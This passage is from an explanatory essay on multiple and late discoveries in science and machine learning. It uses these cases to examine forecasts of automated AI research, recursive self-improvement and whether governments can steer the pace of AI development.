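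METR's own explanations include differences in how much people spend on running the models and how much they disclose. AI companies have reason to keep improvements to their training secret, and the few they announce are hard to compare with the public series. In May 2025, for example, Google DeepMind said its AlphaEvolve system had shortened Gemini's training time by 1%. METR also relied on AI agents to gather the data and expects that some mistakes remain.

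Even a clear acceleration would not have isolated the effect of researcher effort. Language models need chips to run on, so adding copies of them as researchers also adds compute.

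## Ideas that came late, and communities that were kept apart

If the inputs determine when an idea appears, it should appear soon after the last input it needs becomes available. An idea that people could have tested in 1990 but nobody found until 2012 counts against the threshold version of the input thesis. So does a result that one community found and another missed despite having much the same resources.

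### A test for lateness

To find out whether an idea came late, a historian can take four steps:

1. List the earlier ideas, data and machines that the idea requires.
2. Find the date when the last of them arrived.
3. Check that the idea gives a visible benefit in an experiment that researchers could afford at that date.
4. Count the years from then until somebody published the idea.

The third step excludes cases like the rectified linear unit, which did little for the shallow networks of 1989.

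Some ideas that needed little compute came promptly. A network that classifies pictures gives a probability p to the right class, and in early networks the error was a squared difference such as (1 − p)². If p falls from 0.1 to 0.01, this error rises only from 0.81 to 0.98. The cross-entropy error, −log p, doubles from 2.3 to 4.6, so the network gets a much stronger correction for a confident mistake. In its timeline, Bau Lab credits this insight to three concurrent papers from 1987 and 1988, at most two years after backpropagation became popular.

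**Better starting weights** took longer. Each unit adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a random weight. If the weights have variance v, each layer multiplies the signal's variance by about nv. Researchers commonly drew the weights evenly from between −1/√n and 1/√n, which makes nv equal to 1/3. After ten layers, the variance is 59,049 times smaller and the signal 243 times smaller. LeCun and colleagues recommended nv = 1 in 1998. In 2010, Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio published a compromise between preserving the signal going forward and the error signal going back. It cut a deep network's error rate from 27% to 16% on pictures of simple shapes, but only from 1.8% to 1.6% on handwritten digits.

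Compute may explain part of this wait, because it could partly make up for poor starting weights. Also in 2010, Dan Cireşan and colleagues trained a plain network with five hidden layers on a graphics card, without first training the layers one at a time, a step many researchers thought necessary. According to cybertronai's *mnist-deep-mlp*, the network had about 12 million weights, went through the training digits about 800 times and misread 35 of 10,000 test digits. Training it took roughly 3.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which would have taken about 40 days on a good desktop computer from 2000.

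**Batch normalisation**, which ResNet also used, came later still. In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) took the values that one unit produces for a small batch of examples, subtracted their mean and divided by their standard deviation. The values 2, 4, 6 and 8 become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network then multiplies each result by a trained number, γ, and adds another, β, so it can restore the old range if that works better. With batch normalisation, a leading image network reached the same accuracy in one-fourteenth of the training steps.

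Researchers had known since at least 1998 that normalising a network's inputs speeds up training. Ioffe and Szegedy's first experiment with batch normalisation trained a network with three hidden layers of 100 units for 50,000 steps of 60 handwritten digits each, which takes about 1.8 × 10¹² FLOP. An ordinary 1990s workstation running 10 million operations a second would have needed about two days.

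**Dropout**, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues published in 2012, switches off each hidden unit with probability ½ each time the network processes a training example. Units can't learn to rely on particular other units, so the network is less likely to memorise its examples. After training, the network uses all the units, with their outgoing weights halved. The method needs only backpropagation and a random number generator.

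Dropout's benefit on old machines is less certain. xskill's *Deep Neural Nets* summarises the 2022 reconstruction of LeCun's 1989 digit network, to which Andrej Karpathy added several modern techniques, including dropout. The number of misread test digits fell from about 80 to about 30. Chameleon Cloud's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023), a teaching version, points out that such changes need not make the finished network slower to run. But the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from dropout. Dropout is most useful in a network large enough to memorise its data. When compute was scarce, people could avoid memorisation by using a smaller network, which also took less computation.

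| Idea | Last prerequisite | Published | Wait | Affordable test at the start of the wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy error | Backpropagation in wide view, 1986 | 1987–88 | 1–2 years | Yes |
| Better starting weights | Same, 1986 | 1998 in part, 2010 in full | 12–24 years | Probably, though the gain depends on the task |
| Batch normalisation | Advice on normalising inputs, 1998 | 2015 | 17 years | Yes, about two days on a workstation |
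| Dropout | Backpropagation in wide view, 1986 | 2012 | 26 years | Doubtful |

Batch normalisation is the hardest of these for the threshold version to explain. If the discovery rate had averaged even 0.2 per year from 1998, the chance of a 17-year wait would have been about 3%. But these cases can't show how common late ideas are, because anyone who searches for late ideas will find some, just as anyone who searches for near-ties will.

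The rate version explains the late ideas better. They all reached their full form between 2010 and 2015, when many more people were training deep networks. Ioffe and Szegedy cite four other groups who had tried to normalise the values inside a network, most of them between 2012 and 2014. By 2015 the discovery rate was probably high, even though the necessary mathematics and machines were old.

A defender of the threshold version could add "many people who want to train deep networks" to the list of prerequisites, which would shorten the wait for batch normalisation to a few years. This is legitimate because researcher effort is an input. But as with the telescope's lenses, the defender has to name the requirement before looking at when the method appeared.

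### Why late ideas look easy

Batch normalisation is harder to get right than a short description suggests. Suppose a layer adds a trained number b to its input and then subtracts the mean. If the gradient calculation leaves out b's effect on the mean, training may keep raising b to reduce the error. The subtraction cancels every increase, so b grows without limit and the error stays the same. Ioffe and Szegedy saw networks fail this way in early experiments and solved the problem by including the mean and variance in the gradient calculation. A researcher who tried batch normalisation without this fix in 1998 might reasonably have given up.

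The method also needs batches of examples, as *Normalization Propagation* (2016) notes, and many people in the 1990s trained networks on one example at a time. Graphics processors, which handle many examples at once, later made batches attractive. But training on single examples was more a habit than a barrier, since the family-tree network of 1986 added up its slopes over all the training examples before each update.

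Hindsight also makes a two-day experiment look easy, because we now know which one to run. If a researcher in 1998 had 500 equally promising changes to try, testing them all on one workstation would have taken almost three years. Theory might not have narrowed the search much. Ioffe and Szegedy thought batch normalization worked by keeping the distribution of each layer's inputs stable, but in 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues deliberately made those distributions unstable and found that the method still helped.

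### Science divided by the First World War

Separation removes foreclosure, because a community that doesn't hear of its rivals' success can't stop work in response. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) studied the split between scientists in the Allied countries and those in Germany and its partners. The split began in 1914 and outlasted the war because Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies until 1926.

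Stamps in Harvard's library show how much the First World War delayed scientific journals. A German chemistry journal took 26 days from publication to arrive before the war, about 500 days in 1917, and still 100 days in the early 1920s. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918.

Iaria and colleagues collected papers from 160 leading journals and compared how often each cited recent work from its authors' home country, from friendly countries and from enemy countries. The share of citations going to recent enemy work fell by about 85% relative to citations of home work. Citations of the enemy's prewar papers did not fall in this way, which suggests that scientists mostly didn't know about the new work, rather than refusing to cite it.

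They also compared titles using a program that scores them as similar if their words tend to occur in the same contexts. For each paper, they found the most similar recent title from each group of countries. After 1914, similarity to titles from the other camp fell by 0.47 standard deviations relative to similarity to titles from the home country, while similarity to titles from friendly countries did not change significantly. The relative drop was still 0.43 standard deviations after the boycott ended.

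The loss of contact also reduced output. American biochemists had relied on the best research from the other camp, while American biologists had relied on research from home. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% compared with the biologists'. Scientists who depended on foreign work also produced less research that led to a Nobel nomination. The comparison allows for wartime disruption that affected everyone, so it is good evidence that earlier ideas are a separate input to research. The most productive scientists lost the most, so talent and access to new ideas seem to multiply each other's effect.

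### Soviet and American mathematics

The Cold War produced a longer separation. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) describes how Soviet authorities opened letters from abroad and required mathematicians to get permission to publish there. Soviet mathematicians had published almost entirely in Russian since 1936, when the state persecuted Nikolai Luzin partly for sending his best results to foreign journals.

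The two countries came to specialise in different fields. In the late 1980s Americans published about three times as many mathematics papers overall, but on integral equations there were 1.4 Soviet papers for every American one. In statistics there were only 0.06. Money was part of the reason, since Soviet mathematicians had few computers. Politics may explain more, because statistics meant handling sensitive figures. But Borjas and Doran mainly stress history. Andrei Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow that attracted the young Vladimir Arnold, and the United States had no equivalent. John Milnor and Raoul Bott built a similar school in America for the topology of manifolds, and the Soviet Union never caught up in that field because it lacked what Borjas and Doran call a "chance originator".

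When contact resumed around 1990, the share of American citations going to Soviet work roughly tripled. Citations to Soviet papers from before the collapse rose to 40% above their earlier trend, so Americans had been missing results they found useful. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might help. He then learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems.

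Yet the total number of American mathematics papers did not rise much. Of about 1,050 mathematicians who emigrated, 336 went to the United States. Borjas and Doran found that Americans in the same specialities then published less, and that the newcomers' papers roughly made up the difference. Clancy suggests that the most important ideas may already have crossed the Iron Curtain or been found on both sides. The number of university posts and journal pages also hardly grew, so paper counts could miss a real gain in knowledge.

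### Different topics, same main results?

Divergence in topics is weak evidence about the most important ideas, because most papers contain minor ones. Suppose that two communities lose contact for 12 years, and that each finds a typical idea of the other's at a rate of 0.02 per year. Suppose also that one idea in a hundred is important, and that the rate for these is 0.2. Each community will then find 91% of the other's important ideas and 21% of the rest, or 22% overall. If the important ideas were no easier to find than the rest, the total would be 21%, a difference too small to detect by comparing titles.

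Separated research communities have sometimes converged on the same ideas. Leonid Kantorovich worked out linear programming, a method for dividing limited resources, in Leningrad in 1939, and George Dantzig developed it in the United States in 1947. In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook in Toronto and Leonid Levin in Moscow each identified a class of equally hard computing problems, now called NP-complete. These examples are famous, so they show that convergence happens but not how often. Clancy proposes a better test, which is to take the 100 most cited Soviet papers that never reached the West and count how many have an American counterpart.

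Machine learning has its own Soviet case. In 1965 Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa in Kyiv published a way to train networks with many layers. Each unit takes two inputs and fits a formula with six coefficients:

y = a + bx₁ + cx₂ + dx₁² + ex₂² + fx₁x₂.

Ten inputs form 45 pairs, which give 45 candidate units. The computer fits each unit to one set of examples, keeps those that best predict a second set, and uses their outputs as inputs to the next layer. It stops when another layer no longer helps. By 1971 Ivakhnenko had described a network with eight layers.

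The computers of the 1960s could train a deep network, even though most Western researchers then had no good method for training more than one layer. Isolation can't fully explain why few of them took up Ivakhnenko's method, because English versions were available and his 1971 paper appeared in an American engineering journal. Training one layer at a time became popular among neural network researchers only in 2006, in a form too different to count as the same idea.

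### Discoveries that may have needed one person

In 2024 the AI researcher John Wentworth asked readers of the forum LessWrong for examples of highly counterfactual discoveries, meaning ones that nobody else was close to making. He suggested Claude Shannon's information theory, special relativity, penicillin and Louis Pasteur's germ theory. The closest earlier work to Shannon's that Wentworth knew of was 20 years older and lacked the central theorems.

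One reply pointed out that a singleton is hard to verify unless it was ignored for a long time, because quick acceptance stops rival work. The best candidates are therefore neglected discoveries. Évariste Galois died in 1832, his work on the symmetries of equations was published in 1846, and nobody is known to have matched it in between. Barbara McClintock argued in the 1940s that some genes change position, and most geneticists dismissed the idea until molecular evidence arrived in the 1960s and 1970s. Alfred Wegener's continental drift was also suggested, but it is a weaker case because the long delay was in acceptance.

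The strongest answer in *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* may be the round Earth. That answer quotes an article on Jesuit missionaries in China, which says that Greeks of the fourth century BC were the only people ever to work out that the Earth is round, and that everyone else learned it from them. Chinese astronomers watched eclipses for some two thousand years without working it out. If the history is right, a large and capable community had everything it needed to find the idea and still did not find it.

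Special relativity is a poor example by Einstein's own account. He wrote that it was "ripe for discovery in 1905", since Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré already had much of the mathematics. General relativity, his theory of gravity as curved space and time, is a more disputed example. David Hilbert presented closely related equations in November 1915, the same month as Einstein. But Einstein had taken the first step in 1907, when he linked gravity with acceleration. He had also published the idea of curved space-time with Marcel Grossmann in 1913, and lectured at Hilbert's university in the summer of 1915. The two men nearly tied only on the last step, as with the close pairs in machine learning.

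By the test for lateness, general relativity was not late. The last idea it needed, Hermann Minkowski's description of space and time as a single geometry, dates from 1908, only seven years before the theory was finished. An idea can therefore appear soon after it becomes possible and still depend on one person.

Some guess that without Einstein, general relativity might not have arrived until the 1970s. Another route to the theory was probably available before then. In 1939 Markus Fierz and Wolfgang Pauli wrote down equations for a type of particle that could carry a force like weak gravity, and in the 1950s and 1960s other physicists worked from such equations towards Einstein's full theory. But these later physicists already knew his theory, so we can't tell from their dates how long the work would have taken without it.

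## What repeated discovery implies for forecasts and for control of the pace

People who forecast AI progress rarely need the date of a single idea such as general relativity. They want to know how fast methods will improve overall, and for this economists use a research production function. A common form is

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(C, L),

where

- A is the efficiency of the best methods (if they reach the same result with half the compute, A has doubled), and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises;
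- θ is a constant that sets the scale;
- φ expresses how earlier progress affects later progress;
- C is the compute available for research, L is research labour, and F combines the two into an amount of research effort.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, θ · A^(φ−1) · F. If φ is 1, constant effort brings the same percentage improvement every year. If φ is 0, each doubling of A halves the percentage improvement from a given effort, so effort has to double to keep the growth rate constant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that φ is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors.

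When efficiency (A) and research effort (F) both grow steadily, the growth rate of A equals the growth rate of F divided by 1 − φ. Cunningham and colleagues assume that in AI both roughly triple each year, which implies φ = 0. A forecaster who accepts this but expects research effort only to double each year would project that efficiency will also double.

The input thesis, at least in its rate version, makes such a projection reasonable. But forecasters can't use it to determine which ideas will produce the improvement, or whether enough of them remain, because θ and φ describe only the ideas that people have already found. Some improvements have an obvious ceiling. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, a program that uses half of a chip's capacity can become only twice as efficient. Similarly, if a method has two steps that each use five units of compute, eliminating the compute for one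 step would only halve the total, however many ideas went into it. A multiple shows that several groups could reach an idea, but it doesn't show how many ideas are left or how valuable they are.

### Duplicated effort

Every multiple also involves work that somebody need not have done. On Price's tree, N blind attempts on M ideas find

M(1 − e^(−N/M))

different ideas. Going from one attempt per idea to two adds only 37% to the discoveries, and the share of attempts that merely repeat someone else's discovery rises from 37% to 57%. Another doubling adds only 14%.

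Evidence that discoveries were inevitable is also evidence that extra researchers would have added little. If N attempts each land at random on one of M equally likely ideas, the share of ideas that nobody has found is about e^(−N/M), which is also the chance that one more attempt finds something new. If that share is tiny, the discoveries were practically certain, and the next researcher will almost surely repeat one.

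Real researchers waste less than this, because they read each other's papers and avoid solved problems. New results also bring further ideas within reach, so M grows. A second team on the same problem may succeed where the first fails, or finish sooner, so its effort is not entirely wasted.

Forecasters usually allow for duplication by raising F to a power λ. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) calls this a parallelization penalty and takes λ to be at most 1. If λ is 0.45, doubling the effort speeds progress by 37%, the same as on Price's tree. But the next doubling adds another 37% in this formula, compared with 14% on the tree, so a constant λ may greatly exaggerate what a very large workforce can do.

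In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) objects to the standard models on similar grounds. These models imply that enough engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes. In his alternative, effective effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the research inputs or the "parallelization technology" for dividing, coordinating and combining the work. Some experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and extra researchers can't shorten that wait.

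### Would copies of one model duplicate more?

These limits matter because AI could greatly increase the number of researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If expert-level AI systems need no more compute to run than today's, dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though this could be off by about a factor of ten either way.

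Those 20 million might keep having the same ideas. Trammell thinks copies of one model are much less diverse than an equally large human team, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He offers no measurements of diversity, but two studies do. In a study presented in 2025, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had a language model propose 4,000 research ideas on a topic, and only about 200 remained after they removed near-duplicates. Later that year, Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Using models from several companies may therefore not add much diversity.

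The effect on discovery could be large. Price's thousand people found 632 of the 1,000 apples, but a thousand copies that all choose from the same 200 can find at most 200.

These results are only suggestive. Writing a metaphor is very different from planning research, newer models may vary more, and nobody has asked one person for 4,000 ideas as a comparison. A company can also give its copies different problems, or a list of what the others have tried. Trammell expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more diverse than human ones. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as training a small language model faster, for a fixed period, and observing at what group size additional agents mostly repeat work.

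If laboratories used similar models, future near-simultaneous discoveries would also be weaker evidence that ideas arrive when compute and research effort allow. If two laboratories get the same method from the same model, their discoveries are not independent.

### More labour with the same compute

Even a perfectly diverse workforce needs computers for its experiments. How much extra labour helps when C stays fixed depends on how easily one input can replace the other. In the Cobb-Douglas form, a standard formula in economics, effort is a product of powers, such as

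F = C^0.5 · L^0.5.

Doubling L multiplies F by √2, so progress speeds up by 41%. At the other extreme, labour and compute are strict complements, as when each researcher needs one computer to do any work. If every computer already has a researcher, doubling the number of researchers does not speed up progress.

Economists describe these cases, and those between and beyond them, by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 1 for Cobb-Douglas and 0 for strict complements. The table assumes the two inputs start in balance with equal weight. Its last column shows roughly what would happen if a company went from thousands of researchers to millions.

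| How labour and compute combine | Effort with twice the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | 1.41 times | 32 times |
| Partial complements (σ = 0.5) | 1.33 times | 2.0 times |
| Strict complements (σ = 0) | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The first two rows give similar results when labour doubles, but they differ by a factor of 16 when it increases a thousandfold. With σ at 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double the effort. Experience with modest changes in staff is therefore a poor guide to the effects of full automation.

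Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, so if the two substitute easily, companies should have shifted heavily towards compute. The estimate of σ was 2.58, which means that labour can readily replace compute. But AI models also grew, so a test at nearly full size needed more compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted such tests instead of raw compute, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which labour and compute are strict complements.

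The data can't show which estimate is right, because there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. Which estimate is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. The Transformer and the modern mixture of experts suggest that they sometimes can.

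### The dispute over automated research

If AI systems do the research, better methods produce better researchers, who then find better methods. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop could make progress in AI speed up by itself, with human labour, compute and other outside inputs held fixed. They multiply the strengths of its three links:

(progress from research effort) × (research effort from AI capability) × (capability from better methods) > 1.

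Each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. They put the first link, from research inputs to methods, at about 1 because the two have grown at similar rates. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and estimate that a 2.7-fold improvement in methods adds about 6.5 points. The loop then sustains itself if each point raises research effort by at least 15%.

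Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Staff in an Anthropic survey reported that AI made them four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough, especially as the staff probably overestimated the gain, but add that the return on each point is probably rising.

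The conclusion depends on very uncertain numbers. Cunningham and colleagues assume that methods become three times as efficient each year, but one of the estimates they list is tenfold. Using that estimate and changing nothing else would lower the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would exceed it. The average also doesn't show any recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those points was worth about 17%.

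Chan and colleagues, who include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, agree that the gains have not reached the threshold but think they are probably approaching it. They rely on estimates of r, which is λ/(1 − φ) in the notation used here. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and nothing else limits it. The central estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, although two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1. In a calculation that uses average values and ignores any shortage of compute or data, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

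That calculation uses λ = 1.40, so doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Such a high value is hard to reconcile with duplicated work, which should keep λ below 1. If r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months when λ is 1 and nearly four years when λ is 0.5. Duplication with a constant λ therefore delays the acceleration but doesn't prevent it. In Trammell's model, duplication could prevent the acceleration if the means of coordinating researchers improve too slowly.

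There are other reasons to expect less. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low ones, it may make rapid progress for a while and then slow down. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), however, presents a mathematical model in which sharing improvements between organisations can make research as a whole self-amplifying, even when no single organisation's research is. But sharing helps only to the extent that the organisations have found different things, and multiples suggest that their discoveries often overlap.

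Repeated discovery by itself favours neither side. Suppose ten ideas each depend on the one before, and each is discovered at a rate of 2 per year once it comes within reach. The whole chain takes five years on average. If each idea needs only its predecessor, ten times as many independent researchers could finish the chain in six months on average. If each idea also has to wait for a larger computer, extra researchers shorten only the brief search after each computer arrives. Both chains would produce many near-simultaneous discoveries. Someone who argues from such discoveries that compute determines when ideas arrive should therefore doubt that automated researchers could speed up progress much without more compute.

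### From "someone would have found it" to "no one can steer"

Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. They argue that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas could replace it, but nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them. They think full automation will be as hard to refuse as nuclear weapons because any nation that does without it will fall far behind. They concede that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use.

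Near-ties support much less than this. They show that one discoverer was replaceable while everyone else kept working. In the earlier example of 100 equally able researchers and a discovery rate of 2 per year, the expected wait grows from 6 months to about 6.1 if one of them resigns on principle. If a law or an agreement stops 90 of them, it grows to five years. A researcher who hopes to change history by resigning would therefore have little effect, but that has no bearing on what a government can do.

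If inputs determine when ideas arrive, governments can also influence the pace, because taxing, licensing or subsidising inputs is far easier than preventing people from having ideas. Local opposition has already had some effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period, and prepare ways to pause particular research work in data centres. They also warn that a government could abuse these powers to slow every company except one it favours. If automated research can speed up progress on existing chips, restricting new chips will not be enough, and regulators would have to oversee how existing ones are used.

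A rule in one country leaves researchers elsewhere free to continue. If half of the 100 are abroad, stopping the other half only extends the wait from six months to a year. The case for inevitability therefore rests mainly on competition between states and companies, not on repeated discovery. The pressure to compete depends partly on whether they can make agreements and check that others keep them, and they may get better at this.

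Besides delaying technologies, people may be able to change the order in which they arrive. Drago, who co-founded the AI company Workshop Labs, points out that nobody needs bigger arrows before building bigger shields, and that defences against cyberattacks need not come after the attacks. His best example is renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. Near-simultaneous discoveries are not evidence against this, since two groups can find the same idea at the same time after public money has drawn both to the problem. Drago admits that changing the order is hard and expensive. It also works best when the preferred technology ends up competitive, and nobody knows whether AI that assists workers can compete with AI that replaces them.

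Societies can also decide what to do with a technology they already have. Drago notes that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. The record on nuclear weapons is mixed, although Barnett and colleagues offer them as proof that control fails. Several countries built them, but none has used one in war since 1945, and the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to roughly 12,000.

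*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues, accepts a good deal of technological determinism but argues that how an outcome comes about matters even when the outcome is inevitable. Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while in India the process displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. The essay also recognizes the harm of delay, since self-driving cars and new medicines could save many lives. It objects to developers who call themselves "innocent agents of gravity" while choosing to speed up development, which leaves society less time to prepare.
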